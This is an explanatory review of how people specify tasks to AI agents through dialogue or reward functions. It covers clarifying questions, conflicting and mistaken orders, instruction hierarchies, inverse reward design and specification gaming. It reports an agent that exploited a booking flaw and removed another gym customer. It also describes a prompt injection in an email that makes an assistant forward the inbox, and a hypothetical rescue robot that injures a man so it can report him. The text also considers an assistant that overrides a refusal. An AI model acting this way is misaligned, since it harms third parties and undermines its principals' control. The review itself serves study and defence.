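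A missing limit can also harm people other than the user. In 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that a man named Andrew had used Claude through OpenClaw to book a gym class, a case retold in TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class was harmless*. The agent exploited a flaw in the booking software to reserve a place earlier than the gym normally allowed. When Andrew asked whether it could move him up a waiting list, it removed another customer who was ahead of him. He then asked it to put that customer back, and it replied that it couldn't.

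### Could better inference replace questions?

A better model could need to ask fewer questions, just as a colleague who knows the administrator well needs to ask her less than a stranger does. Playtech relays a report that Anthropic is working on a model that infers people's intentions better when instructions are incomplete, though none of the studies described here tested it. The tool-use results already show models filling in missing background knowledge without help. Inference can also help agents choose when to ask. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that asked little on simple coding tasks and more on complex ones, and closed the performance gap with agents that had full instructions.

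The worse a mistake would be, the more confident an agent should be before it relies on inference instead of asking. In the example of the old videos, a wrong deletion was 100 times as bad as asking, so the assistant should still ask even if inferring the administrator's wishes raised its confidence from 80% to 95%.

An agent also can't infer what it has no evidence about. If three code branches fit the description "the old one" equally well, and nothing in the project shows which one is meant, even a perfect reasoner will pick the right branch only a third of the time. More often there is some evidence, such as the date of the last change, and an agent should check it before interrupting anyone. But the operations agents looked for clues in their surroundings, and many then acted on an object that merely seemed plausible.

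In the gym case, the agent may have understood its user, Andrew, who did want to move up the list, but it didn't respect the gym's rules or the other customer's place. Asking Andrew first would have given him a chance to object, though even with his approval the agent wouldn't have been entitled to remove someone else. An agent needs to infer more than its user's wishes to notice limits like this.

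Better inference could even lead agents to ask more questions. When the restrictions were missing in Huang and colleagues' tests, agents asked in only about one run in twenty, and the instruction contained no hint that a rule might exist. A model that recognised that people usually protect private documents would have had a reason to ask before opening them.

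## What happens when instructions conflict or are mistaken?

An agent may have all the instructions it needs and still be unable to follow them because some conflict or one is wrong. The administrator's shared drive can illustrate four cases.

| Case | What the assistant receives | What it has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions it can't follow together | "Free 200 GB", "Don't touch the backups" and "Don't delete the videos" | Which instruction gives way |
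| A revised instruction | "Delete the old videos", and later "Keep the videos" | Whether the second replaces the first, and for how long |
| Instructions from people with different authority | The administrator wants the videos deleted, but company policy is to keep recordings for seven years | Who can overrule whom |
| A mistaken instruction or answer | "Yes, delete them", from an administrator who is thinking of another folder | Whether to rely on what she said |

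The cases need different remedies. Always following the latest instruction works fairly well for revisions, but it can do harm in the other three cases.

### Finding the instructions that clash

An assistant that compares instructions two at a time will miss a conflict that arises only when three are combined. Suppose an administrator asks it to free 200 GB on a drive that holds 120 GB of caches, 90 GB of old videos and 150 GB of backups. If she bans deleting only the backups, the assistant can free 210 GB, and if she bans deleting only the videos, it can free 270 GB. If she bans deleting both, it can delete only the caches, so it can't free 200 GB.

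Suppose she has also told it to clear the caches first and to finish by noon. The assistant can find the clash by leaving out one instruction at a time and checking whether any plan satisfies the rest:

1. Without "Free 200 GB", a plan exists, so the instruction is part of the clash and goes back in.
2. Without the ban on deleting backups, a plan exists, so the ban goes back in.
3. Without the ban on deleting videos, a plan exists, so this ban goes back in too.
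4. Without "Clear the caches first", there is still no plan, so this instruction stays out.
5. Without "Finish by noon", there is still no plan, so this one stays out as well.

That leaves the goal and the two bans, and relaxing any one of them would resolve the clash. The method needs only one check per instruction, although each check can be a hard planning problem. If the instructions contain several clashes, the method finds one, which may not be the smallest, and the assistant has to run it again after each repair.

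The assistant can then ask, "I can free only 120 GB without deleting videos or backups. Is that enough, or may I delete 80 GB from one of them?" The administrator can answer this without working out why the job is impossible. If the bans were penalties in a reward function, the assistant would have no conflict to report, because some plan would always score highest.

### When a later instruction replaces an earlier one

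When the same person gives two conflicting instructions about the same thing, an agent can usually follow the later one, since people often change their minds. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's rules for its models, describes a more careful version of this principle, in which explicit instructions override implicit ones of equal authority, and later instructions override earlier ones only if that doesn't settle the conflict. So if the administrator bans deleting backups and later says, "I need as much room as you can make," the ban still holds.

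The age of the instructions is a poor guide to resolving the three-way conflict. If the ban on deleting backups is a standing rule from last month, it is the oldest of the three, and an assistant that dropped the oldest would delete backups even though the administrator said nothing about them today.

Revising an instruction can also create a conflict. When the administrator withdraws her permission to delete videos, she may not notice that the assistant can no longer meet the 200 GB goal. If the assistant has already deleted 30 GB of videos, obeying the new instruction won't bring them back, so it should tell her what it deleted and whether it can restore anything.

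It may also be unclear whether she has changed her mind. Suppose she had old videos deleted last month but wants them kept this month. She may have decided to keep videos from now on, or auditors may need to see the recordings. If it's for an audit, she will want old videos deleted again afterward, but an assistant that remembers only the latest instruction will continue to keep them.

### Contradictions as a sign of a missing concept

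The robot Rosie treated every instruction as correct, but Laird and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail in noisy surroundings or with a novice instructor. They were studying how feedback from the environment could correct what Rosie had learned.

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) also assumes that the teacher is always right, but its agent uses this assumption to detect its own misunderstandings. If the teacher seems to contradict herself, the agent concludes that it has misunderstood her.

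In the main example, the agent grows barley. Each season it observes the conditions, chooses the grain, fertiliser and other treatments, and receives a reward. It starts out unaware of some things that matter, such as fungus and fungicide, and is unlikely to discover them just by planting more barley. An expert watches and sometimes points out that a different choice would have been better in the circumstances. She means all the circumstances she can see, but the agent thinks she means only those it knows about, such as soil type and rainfall.

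The agent handles her advice as follows:

1. It interprets the new message using the concepts it has.
2. It checks whether this interpretation is consistent with its interpretations of her earlier messages.
3. Suppose she recommended pesticide in one season and advises against it in another, and the agent can see no difference between the two. It infers that it is unaware of some feature that matters.
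4. It asks what was different. She might answer that the temperature was high.
5. It adds temperature to its model. It drops its old interpretations of her advice, but keeps anything that follows from her messages however it interprets them, such as the fact that pesticide is an option.

Rewards can also reveal a gap in the agent's knowledge. If two seasons match on every factor the agent believes affects its reward, but the rewards differ, it asks the expert what else affects the reward. The expert might mention bad publicity. If the agent can't work out what a feature affects, it asks about that too.

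In the shared drive example, the assistant could ask the administrator, "You had the old videos deleted last month. What is different now?" If the administrator answers that there is an audit, the assistant learns when to keep videos and when to delete them.

Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten randomly generated decision problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables. The agent started out aware of two variables and learned from a total of 3,000 trials and messages. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50. The table shows policy error, the average amount by which the expected reward of the agent's final policy falls short of the best possible. It gives results for the problems where the method did best and worst, averaged over 100 runs.

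| Agent | Policy error, best case | Policy error, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores evidence that doesn't fit its starting concepts | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Full method | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Full method, but discards its earlier estimates when it learns a new concept | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The third row shows that when the agent revises its beliefs, it does better to keep what the new concept doesn't contradict. The method's advantage was mainly in the final policy. Its total reward over the learning period was at most 0.7% higher than that of the agent that ignored the evidence.

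When the expert commented on almost any mistake, she sent up to 15 times as many messages. The agent's policy improved sooner, but its total reward in the best case fell by 30%, partly because it lost a turn in the field every time she spoke.

The expert was a program that used a formal language and was never wrong. When a teacher can make mistakes, a contradiction doesn't necessarily mean the agent has missed something. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden feature reverses the right advice, and that 5% of the teacher's messages are wrong, independently. When two messages contradict each other, the chance that a hidden feature is responsible is only 51% (0.1 × 0.905 against 0.9 × 0.095). If the agent asks what differed between the two situations, a teacher who misspoke may think up a difference that doesn't matter, so the agent should first ask whether she meant both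 messages.

### When the answer may be wrong

In the earlier example, the payoffs were 10 for deleting the videos if the administrator was happy for them to go, −100 for deleting them if she wasn't, and −1 for asking her. With an 80% chance that she was happy for them to go, asking was worth 7, but this assumed her answer would be right.

Suppose instead that 5% of her answers are wrong, perhaps because she is thinking of another folder. The probabilities are then:

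| | She answers yes | She answers no |
|---|---|---|
| She is happy for them to go | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| She wants to keep them | 0.01 | 0.19 |

If the assistant deletes the videos only when the user says yes, asking is worth 0.76 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 − 1 = 5.6, compared with 7 if her answers were always right. Mistaken refusals are four times as common as mistaken permissions, but they account for only 0.4 of this drop, while mistaken permissions account for 1. In general, if a proportion r of her answers are right, asking is worth 28r − 21, so it is worthwhile only if more than 75% of them are right.

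The assistant could ask her to confirm a yes, but here the second question would lower the value slightly, to 5.4. If a wrong deletion lost 1,000 points, one yes wouldn't be enough to justify deleting the videos, but two would be, and planning to ask twice would be worth about 5.

This assumes her two answers are independent, which they won't be if she has the wrong folder in mind both times. Asking "Are you sure?" is therefore a weak check. The assistant would do better to give her new information, such as a list of some of the recordings it is about to delete.

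An agent that allows for wrong answers may also start to disregard refusals. Suppose the assistant is 99.8% sure that the administrator is happy for it to delete the videos. If she tells it to leave them alone, it will still be 96% sure. In this example, deleting them has a positive expected value if the assistant is more than about 91% sure, so it would go ahead. Its mistake is to treat her refusal only as evidence of what she wants. The refusal also withdraws the assistant's authority to delete the videos, whether or not she is right about them.

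### Should an agent obey a mistaken order?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the case for treating a person's orders as evidence of what she wants. The robot learns from these orders, whereas in the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the agent's uncertainty about the person as given.

At each step, she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or chooses another. The value of an action a is a weighted sum of its features. She knows the weights, and the robot doesn't. She also makes mistakes, though serious ones are less likely:

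P(she orders a) ∝ exp(value of a / β)

The higher β is, the more mistakes she makes. Their simulations used β = 2. At that value, if there were only two actions and one was worth 2 points more, she would order the better one 73% of the time. A robot that always obeyed her would lose an average of 0.54 points per order compared with one that always chose the better action. With β = 0.5, she would order the better action 98% of the time, and the average loss would be 0.04 points.

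Milli and colleagues measure the benefit of departing from orders by the autonomy advantage:

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* proves that a robot can do better than one that always obeys, unless the person giving the orders never errs. The better robot averages over the preference weights that could explain her orders so far, and chooses the best action for that average. With enough orders, it learns to follow only those that are right. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain over an obedient robot, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

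For example, the assistant may have learned from months of the administrator's clean-up orders that she always keeps the current year's recordings. If she then types "Delete the 2026 recordings" when she means 2016, the assistant could use this to avoid carrying out her mistake.

The proof relies on the robot having the right model of the person. Suppose the assistant assumes that the administrator cares only about how much space it frees and how many folders it deletes, and she says, "Delete the caches." No weights on those two features make that the single best choice. If she wants more space, deleting the backups frees 150 GB instead of 120 GB for the same number of folders, and if she wants less, deleting the videos frees only 90 GB. The assistant will conclude that she has made a mistake, and it may delete the backups instead. Her order was sensible because programs can rebuild the caches,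 but the assistant's model has no feature for that.

In the simulations, a robot whose model lacked relevant features obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features was more obedient and still did better than the one that always obeyed. Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

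The robot can also test its own model. It obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether the ordered action is the best one under those weights. Unless the model can account for nearly all of the orders, the robot assumes that the model is missing features and continues to obey. A robot that used this check did better than one that didn't when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

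The check relies on maximum likelihood, a simple method that chooses the weights that make the person's orders most probable. A robot that uses this method obeys any first order that some set of weights could justify. Having the wrong value for β doesn't change its actions, because the error multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The robot that averages over possible weights is optimal when its model is right, but it may act differently if it has the wrong value for β.

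Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but for now should err on the side of obedience. Their model leaves out some reasons for caution. In the model, each step is independent, so no action has lasting effects, and the person doesn't lose trust in a robot that overrides her.

Their robot also can't speak, so it can only obey or disobey. An assistant in conversation can ask, "You usually keep this year's recordings. Did you mean 2016?" If she mistyped the year, she can correct it. If she didn't, the assistant may learn about a feature that its model lacked. Erring on the side of obedience would be a bad policy for an order to delete something permanently. The assistant should question such an order if it looks wrong. A mistaken order to stop or to leave something alone usually does less harm, so the assistant can obey first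 and ask afterwards.

### Whose instruction counts?

Language models receive the instructions of developers, users and strangers as text in a single conversation. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker could exploit this. In its example, a user asks an email assistant to read the latest message. The message contains an order to forward every email in the inbox to the sender, and the assistant obeys it. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, hides instructions in material the model processes. The paper attributes such failures to models giving the same priority to text from every source.

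"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) proposes a ranking in which the developer's system message comes first, then the user's messages, and then content from tools, such as emails and web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. Otherwise the model should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't continue without following it. A car-sales chatbot should therefore speak Spanish if a customer asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell a car for $1.

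"The Instruction Hierarchy" trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two main kinds of example. When instructions were compatible, it split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed them at different priority levels, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, it trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-priority one.

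Training improved by 63% the model's defence against attempts to extract its system message. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the instruction hierarchy to five levels and treats violations of higher levels as more serious. According to the paper, no earlier published method went beyond three or four levels or tested every pair of levels against each other. Going from three levels to five raises the number of pairs that can conflict from three to ten.

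OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy and instruction has an authority level, and that when two conflict, models should follow the letter and spirit of the higher-ranking one. Users and developers can't override hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, but they can change defaults. A user who asks to be roasted, for example, can override the policy against abuse. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer response. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec.

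When an agent asks someone to resolve a conflict, the options it offers should also depend on that person's authority. Suppose the ban on deleting videos comes from company policy, which the developer put in the system message. The administrator can accept less free space or allow the assistant to delete some backups, but she can't waive the policy. The assistant should offer her only those two options, or refer her to someone who can change the policy.

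Ranking instructions by who gave them can't settle a clash between instructions from the same person. It also doesn't reveal mistakes, so a developer's mistaken instruction outranks a user's correct one. A person with authority can still give an order for a false reason. The administrator might say, "Delete the videos, since we have copies in the archive," when the archive is empty. An assistant that considers only her authority will delete them, but one that checks the archive can warn her first. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 update to the Spec clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

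Text with no authority can still contain useful information. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore every instruction on a web page. If the assistant did the same with files, it would ignore a note in the video folder that reads "Legal hold, do not delete". The note's unknown author can't give the assistant orders, but the note is a reason to check with the administrator before deleting anything. If the note is a hoax, she has lost a minute answering a question. But if the assistant obeyed a note telling it to delete the backups, she could lose them all.

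## How do dialogue and reward compare on the same task, and can they be combined?

None of the studies described here directly compares dialogue with reward. That would require asking the same people to specify the same task both as a reward function and in conversation, then measuring their effort and the agent's behaviour. Some studies come closer by comparing an agent that has to find out the task with one that already knows it, or by comparing questions with other ways of stating a preference.

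### Learning a task by watching a partner

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained an assistant to work out what a person wants while the two play a game. The game takes place on a five-by-five grid with ten objects of two kinds, such as lemons and plums. Both players move at the same time, for ten steps. Each object of the right kind adds 1 to their joint score, and each of the wrong kind subtracts 1. Only one player, the principal, knows which kind is right. The two can't talk, so the assistant has to infer the task from the principal's movements.

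During training, a program plays the principal and learns together with the assistant. The right kind of object changes from game to game, and the two programs receive no reward until a game is over, so the assistant can't find the right kind by collecting an object and checking the score. After training, a person plays the principal.

In a first test, with programs as both principal and assistant, the pair scored 4.6 on average. The principal scored 4.0 alone, and the pair scored 4.9 when the assistant knew from the start which kind of object to collect, so having to work out the task lost them only 0.3 points. When the researchers subtracted 0.4 points for each of the principal's moves, the principal mostly stood still and the assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. In another version, the assistant developed a way to ask a kind of question by moving to where the principal could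 see it. The principal answered by stepping towards an object only if the assistant should collect it.

Ten people who didn't know the research then played 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone.

| Players | Average joint score |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 3.8 |
| Person with the assistant | 4.2 |
| Trained principal with the assistant | 4.6 |
| Person with the assistant, leaving out games in which it misread the task | 4.7 |

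The assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout 12% of the games. The table implies an average score of about 0.5 in those games, far below what people scored alone. If the assistant misread the task in about a fifth of games, people would do as well without it. When it understood the task, it worked with people as well as with its training partner, so its remaining problem was learning what the person wanted.

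The players wrote no reward function and gave no formal demonstrations, but the designers still needed a reward to train the assistant. Training took about four million games (40,000 rounds of 100), and 64% of the training runs failed. Woodward and colleagues note that the assistant can learn only from the kinds of behaviour that emerged in training. The comparison with a person working alone shows that the assistant was useful, but it doesn't show that specifying a task this way is better than writing a reward function.

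### Questions, prompts and labelled examples

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared several ways of telling a model what one wants. They gave 388 people five minutes each to convey their preferences on one subject: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. Some participants wrote a prompt. Others answered GPT-4's open questions, answered its yes-or-no questions, or judged borderline cases it invented. For the articles, two more groups labelled examples from an existing collection. The participants and GPT-4 then judged new cases separately, and the researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to each person's answer.

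Questions beat written prompts in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the measure also accounted for speed. Yes-or-no questions beat prompts on all three subjects, although the study was too small to establish this for the moral questions. For the articles, the question-based methods, especially open questions, did significantly better than labelled examples. Participants generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a prompt, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example.

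On email addresses, written prompts made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information. This may be noise, but some people described their preferences wrongly. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". A borderline case can reveal such a mistake before the model relies on it.

This is the best evidence here on human effort, but the task was predicting opinions, and no agent had to act on the answers. Labelling examples is also only a rough stand-in for writing a reward function.

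More recent work compares asking with not asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained models to ask simulated users about incomplete requests. Training raised the utility the models recovered by about 50 points when they had to ask a fixed number of questions. The gain mostly disappeared when they couldn't ask, so it depended largely on asking rather than on better guessing. When the models could choose how many questions to ask, they asked too few. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compares answer quality and effort across plain prompts, prompts improved with a checklist, and clarifying questions. Neither study includes a reward function written by the user.

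### Skill, data, corrections and trade-offs

The evidence on how much skill each method requires is indirect. Over half the participants in Booth and colleagues' study submitted a faulty reward function, while most people who taught the cooking program VAL in words succeeded. But VAL's teachers could program too, and the two games are too different to learn much from comparing the failure rates.

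*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) provides a closer test of data and final behaviour. The researchers trained an agent to follow 990 instructions about moving coloured blocks, such as putting a red circle above a blue square. To reward such an agent by hand, a designer has to decide what each instruction means and write a program that checks every instruction against the state of the world. The researchers decided, arbitrarily, that "above" meant immediately above.

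Their alternative learns the reward from examples, each of which pairs an instruction with a finished arrangement of blocks:

1. A reward model learns to distinguish these arrangements from the states the agent produces.
2. The agent receives 1 whenever the reward model thinks its state probably satisfies the instruction, and 0 otherwise.
3. As the agent improves, more of its own states are correct, and the reward model would wrongly learn to reject them. The researchers therefore discard the 75% of the agent's states that the model rates most highly and use only the rest as examples of failure.

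The agent succeeded in 99.5% of its attempts, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on the hand-written reward. It reached 60% with 8,000 examples, and the best results needed more than 100,000. Rosie could learn a goal from one example and a few corrections, but its designers had already built in much of what it needed to know about objects and actions.

Corrections are difficult in reward-based teaching when a person gives the rewards live. Wang (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, found that people's feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving. They tend to praise improvement, so an action that earns praise early in training can earn criticism later. In one example, a trainer gives a robot a large reward for moving towards a flag and a small punishment for moving away. If these are worth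 +2 and −1, the robot gains a point every time it steps forward and back, so it can collect reward forever without reaching the flag. Wang presents a learning method, COACH, that can interpret this kind of feedback. Co-Reyes and colleagues' 2019 study, which found spoken-style corrections easier to give than reward functions, remains the most direct evidence on ease of correction.

No study covered here tests whether people state trade-offs better in numbers or in words. Numbers are more definite than words, but many participants in Booth and colleagues' study chose the wrong numbers.

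### Reading a reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind, instead of taking it literally. The paper compares this to how people interpret speech. "Some of the apples are red" usually implies that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

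The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she wrote it for:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average true reward earned by the behaviour that the written reward produces in that environment. A higher β means the agent assumes she is better at writing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward, given the written reward.

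Suppose the administrator of the shared drive writes the function from the earlier section, one point per gigabyte freed minus one per folder deleted, while testing on a drive that has caches and videos but no backups. The assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that losing the backups would really subtract 200 points. Adding a penalty for deleting backups would not have changed the behaviour on the test drive, so its absence is not evidence either way, and the chance stays at 50%. If the test drive had contained backups, omitting the penalty would have been evidence that they don't matter, and the chance that they do would have fallen to 22%, assuming β = 0.02 and a choice between only these two functions.

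The assistant then has to choose a plan for the real drive. Emptying it scores 357 if the backups don't matter and 157 if they do, an average of 257. The intended plan scores 208 either way. An assistant that maximises the average still empties the drive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have their agent choose the plan with the highest worst-case score, which here is the intended plan.

"Inverse Reward Design" reports tests on a simulated robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer's map contained no lava, but 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that took its reward literally might walk through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided it when its sensors identified each type of terrain. It also avoided lava without a lava sensor when the reward was a simple function of its raw observations. Results were much worse when the robot had to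 classify the terrain first, because it could mistake lava for the target.

The rewards in these tests were not written by people. The method also needs the true reward to be among those the agent considers. Planning for the worst case makes an agent avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect it to be important to ask the designer follow-up questions. On the drive, the assistant could ask, "Your test drive had no backups. May I delete these?"

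*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each test environment instead of one that has to work in all of them, and infers the true reward from the whole set. However, its robot plans for the average of the rewards it considers possible, so it ignores its uncertainty about which one is right, and ignoring that uncertainty is what leads an agent to empty the drive.

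### From a lesson to a formula to a reward

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for describing what happens over time. It has symbols for "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U), so it can express goals, prohibitions and the order of actions. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) used it to teach a robot to set a table.

Suppose the robot has watched two demonstrations and considers two formulas possible:

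- φ₁ = G ¬fork ∧ F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate), with probability 0.3
- φ₂ = G ¬fork ∧ F bowl, with probability 0.7

Both formulas require the robot to place the bowl eventually and never place the fork (¬ means "not"). The first also forbids placing the bowl before the plate. The robot turns its beliefs into a reward that it receives at the end of the task. Each formula adds its probability to the reward if the robot has satisfied it, and subtracts that probability if not.

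| What the robot does | Satisfies φ₁? | Satisfies φ₂? | Reward | Probability that the teacher accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places the plate, then the bowl | Yes | Yes | 1 | 100% |
| Places only the bowl | No | Yes | 0.4 | 70% |
| Places the fork | No | No | −1 | 0% |

The robot keeps track of the part of each formula it still has to satisfy and includes this in its state, so that it can tell whether it has followed an order. Adding history to the state is also the remedy described earlier for tasks that no Markov reward can express, but here the formula determines which history to keep.

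Without a teacher, the robot places the plate and then the bowl, which satisfies both formulas. With a teacher, it can ask whether a way of doing the task is acceptable by performing it, and it chooses the way it is most uncertain about. Here it places only the bowl. If the teacher accepts this, φ₂ becomes much more likely, and if she rejects it, φ₁ does.

In simulation, robots that chose their questions this way came closer to the true formula than robots that saw only demonstrations or asked random questions. Robots that saw only demonstrations were often confident in a wrong formula, perhaps because repeated similar examples made coincidental patterns look like rules.

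Shah and colleagues then had 27 people teach a real robot to set a table, using two demonstrations and three questions each. Eleven of them had previous experience with robots or automated systems. The robot set the table correctly in all three test runs for every participant, but the formula it ranked most likely was correct for only 16 of them. In the other cases, it acted correctly without having learned exactly what the teacher wanted, so correct behaviour in a few tests is weak evidence that an agent has understood a task.

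This teaching involved no verbal dialogue. It is also unsafe for the robot to ask a question by performing something it can't undo. Wang added language by training a model to translate people's own sentences into a related logic. He also showed that non-experts could break complex tasks into simpler units for the agent to learn.

### Letting a language model write the reward

A person can also describe a task in words and leave the reward function to a language model. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the standard example. It works in rounds:

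1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes several reward functions as programs.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy with each one.
3. A separate measure of success scores the policies.
4. GPT-4 reads a summary of the training statistics and revises the most promising function.

The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Eureka could also use people's comments to edit the reward code. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that another system, Text2Reward, relies on such comments and matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks.

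These results don't show that a language model can work out what a vague request means. Eureka's tasks came with a measure of success, so the model only had to find a reward that made learning effective. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) repeats the procedure with GPT-6 Astra, but also has the agent build the task environment and the evaluator. If the evaluator omits something the user wants, using that evaluator to revise the reward won't correct the omission.

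Another problem is that Eureka gives the model only statistics, such as the mean, minimum and maximum of each part of the reward. *RDA* (2026) instead has a model examine images of the robot's behaviour and look for what went wrong. *RDA*'s version of Eureka's prompt can also weaken a user's prohibitions, because it asks for a large, one-time reward for success and a weighted sum of all the other components. If a user says "never touch the glass" and the model follows this format, the ban becomes a weighted penalty that other rewards can outweigh.

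In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a programmer supplies the task reward, and the model writes an additional reward for how the user wants the task done. The additional reward can depend on both the previous subtask and the next one, so it can express a preferred order of subtasks.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a language model to judge preferences according to a written specification, then builds a reward from those judgements. This reward usually matched the true reward better than one the model wrote directly, but it did worse in one traffic task and needed many more calls to the model. The researchers derived the specifications from the true reward, so a real user's description would probably be less faithful to it.

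The different combinations preserve different parts of what the person said:

| Method | What the person provides | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | A reward function and the environment she wrote it for | Doubt about cases she hadn't considered | Her reasons, and any answers, unless designers add questions |
| Temporal logic | Demonstrations and verdicts, or sentences to translate | Goals, bans and required orders | Her reasons, and how much she prefers one acceptable result to another |
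| Reward code | A description and later comments | Trade-offs, in a form she can inspect | Doubt about what she meant, and often the difference between a ban and a preference |

Anyone who can read reward code can see what the robot was supposed to optimise. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the code must both run and reflect the original intent. A computer can check that the code runs, but checking that it reflects the intent usually requires the user, who may not read code. Reading the reward back to her in plain language would help, as it did with Rosie's goals.

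### Which tasks suit which method?

The case for reward is strongest where people can perform or recognise a skill but can't describe it precisely. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis*, had a language model design a controller for a simulated racing car. The model could specify that the car should stay near the centre of the track, but not how hard it should steer to get back there. The controller learned this from a single human demonstration.

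Knowing the general principles was not enough for the model to match the human driver. After imitating the demonstration, its first controller scored 767, compared with the driver's 871. The model then wrote tests for the controller, found that it steered towards the centre in only 15% of the steps it spent off the track, and revised the design. The new controller scored 882 after imitation, and about 900 after it had also practised for reward. The final gain is small, but it shows how a reward can take an agent beyond its teacher. Language models can also write the rewards for such skills, as in *Text2Touch* (2025), which trains a robot hand to manipulate objects by touch.

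However, practice is only an option when the training it requires is feasible. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes that methods like Eureka need many full training runs, whereas its method revises the robot's control program after a single trial. The single-trial method is faster and easier to interpret, but performs less well on tasks that benefit from extensive training.

Dialogue is more useful than reward when the task is new, the agent already has the skills it needs, and the main uncertainty is about what the person wants. For example, if an assistant already knows how to delete files but not which ones the administrator wants to keep, she can tell it in one sentence.

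Many jobs need both reward and dialogue. A household robot could learn to carry a full bowl of soup by practicing with a reward for speed and a penalty for spills. Its owner could then tell it to bring a particular bowl, keep off the carpet and stop when the guests leave. If the robot enforces the carpet ban with a safety filter rather than adding it to the reward, she can lift the ban without retraining the robot to carry soup.

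## Does teaching by dialogue prevent specification gaming?

In *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning*, Scheutz uses an invented case to show that a machine can take a goal too literally even when a person has explained it in words. Rescuers tell a robot to search collapsed buildings and report the wounded people it finds. The robot finds a man who is trapped but unhurt. Because it can't report him as wounded, it injures him and then reports him.

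Specification gaming becomes possible when a planner pursues the goal. Scheutz suggests that the robot might use a partial satisfaction planner, a program that chooses which goals to pursue when it can't achieve them all. Suppose the planner gains 10 points for each report of a wounded person and loses 1 for each action. Leaving an uninjured man alone scores 0. Injuring him and then reporting him takes two actions and scores 10 − 2 = 8, so the planner will choose that unless something rules it out.

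The same sentence could have produced a safer goal, namely that by the end the robot has reported everyone who is wounded:

for every person x, if wounded(x), then reported(x)

An unhurt man already satisfies this condition, so the robot gains nothing by injuring him. The two goals differ only for people who aren't wounded when the robot arrives. Reading the goal back might not reveal the difference, because "I should report as many wounded people as I can" would sound right to most rescuers.

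A ban on injuring people would rule out this plan, but the robot could still wait for falling rubble to injure them. Scheutz thinks that such cases are hard to prevent without explicit constraints, and that instructors leave out many constraints because they seem obvious. Someone who tells a robot to build a fence doesn't add that it mustn't take apart the neighbour's fence for materials, and someone who asks for a Thanksgiving turkey assumes the turkey is already dead.

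### What dialogue is supposed to change

The argument for dialogue is that it removes the causes of gaming found in written reward functions. The administrator of the shared drive can ban an action no matter how much space it would free, say when the job ends, and answer the agent's questions about cases she hadn't considered.

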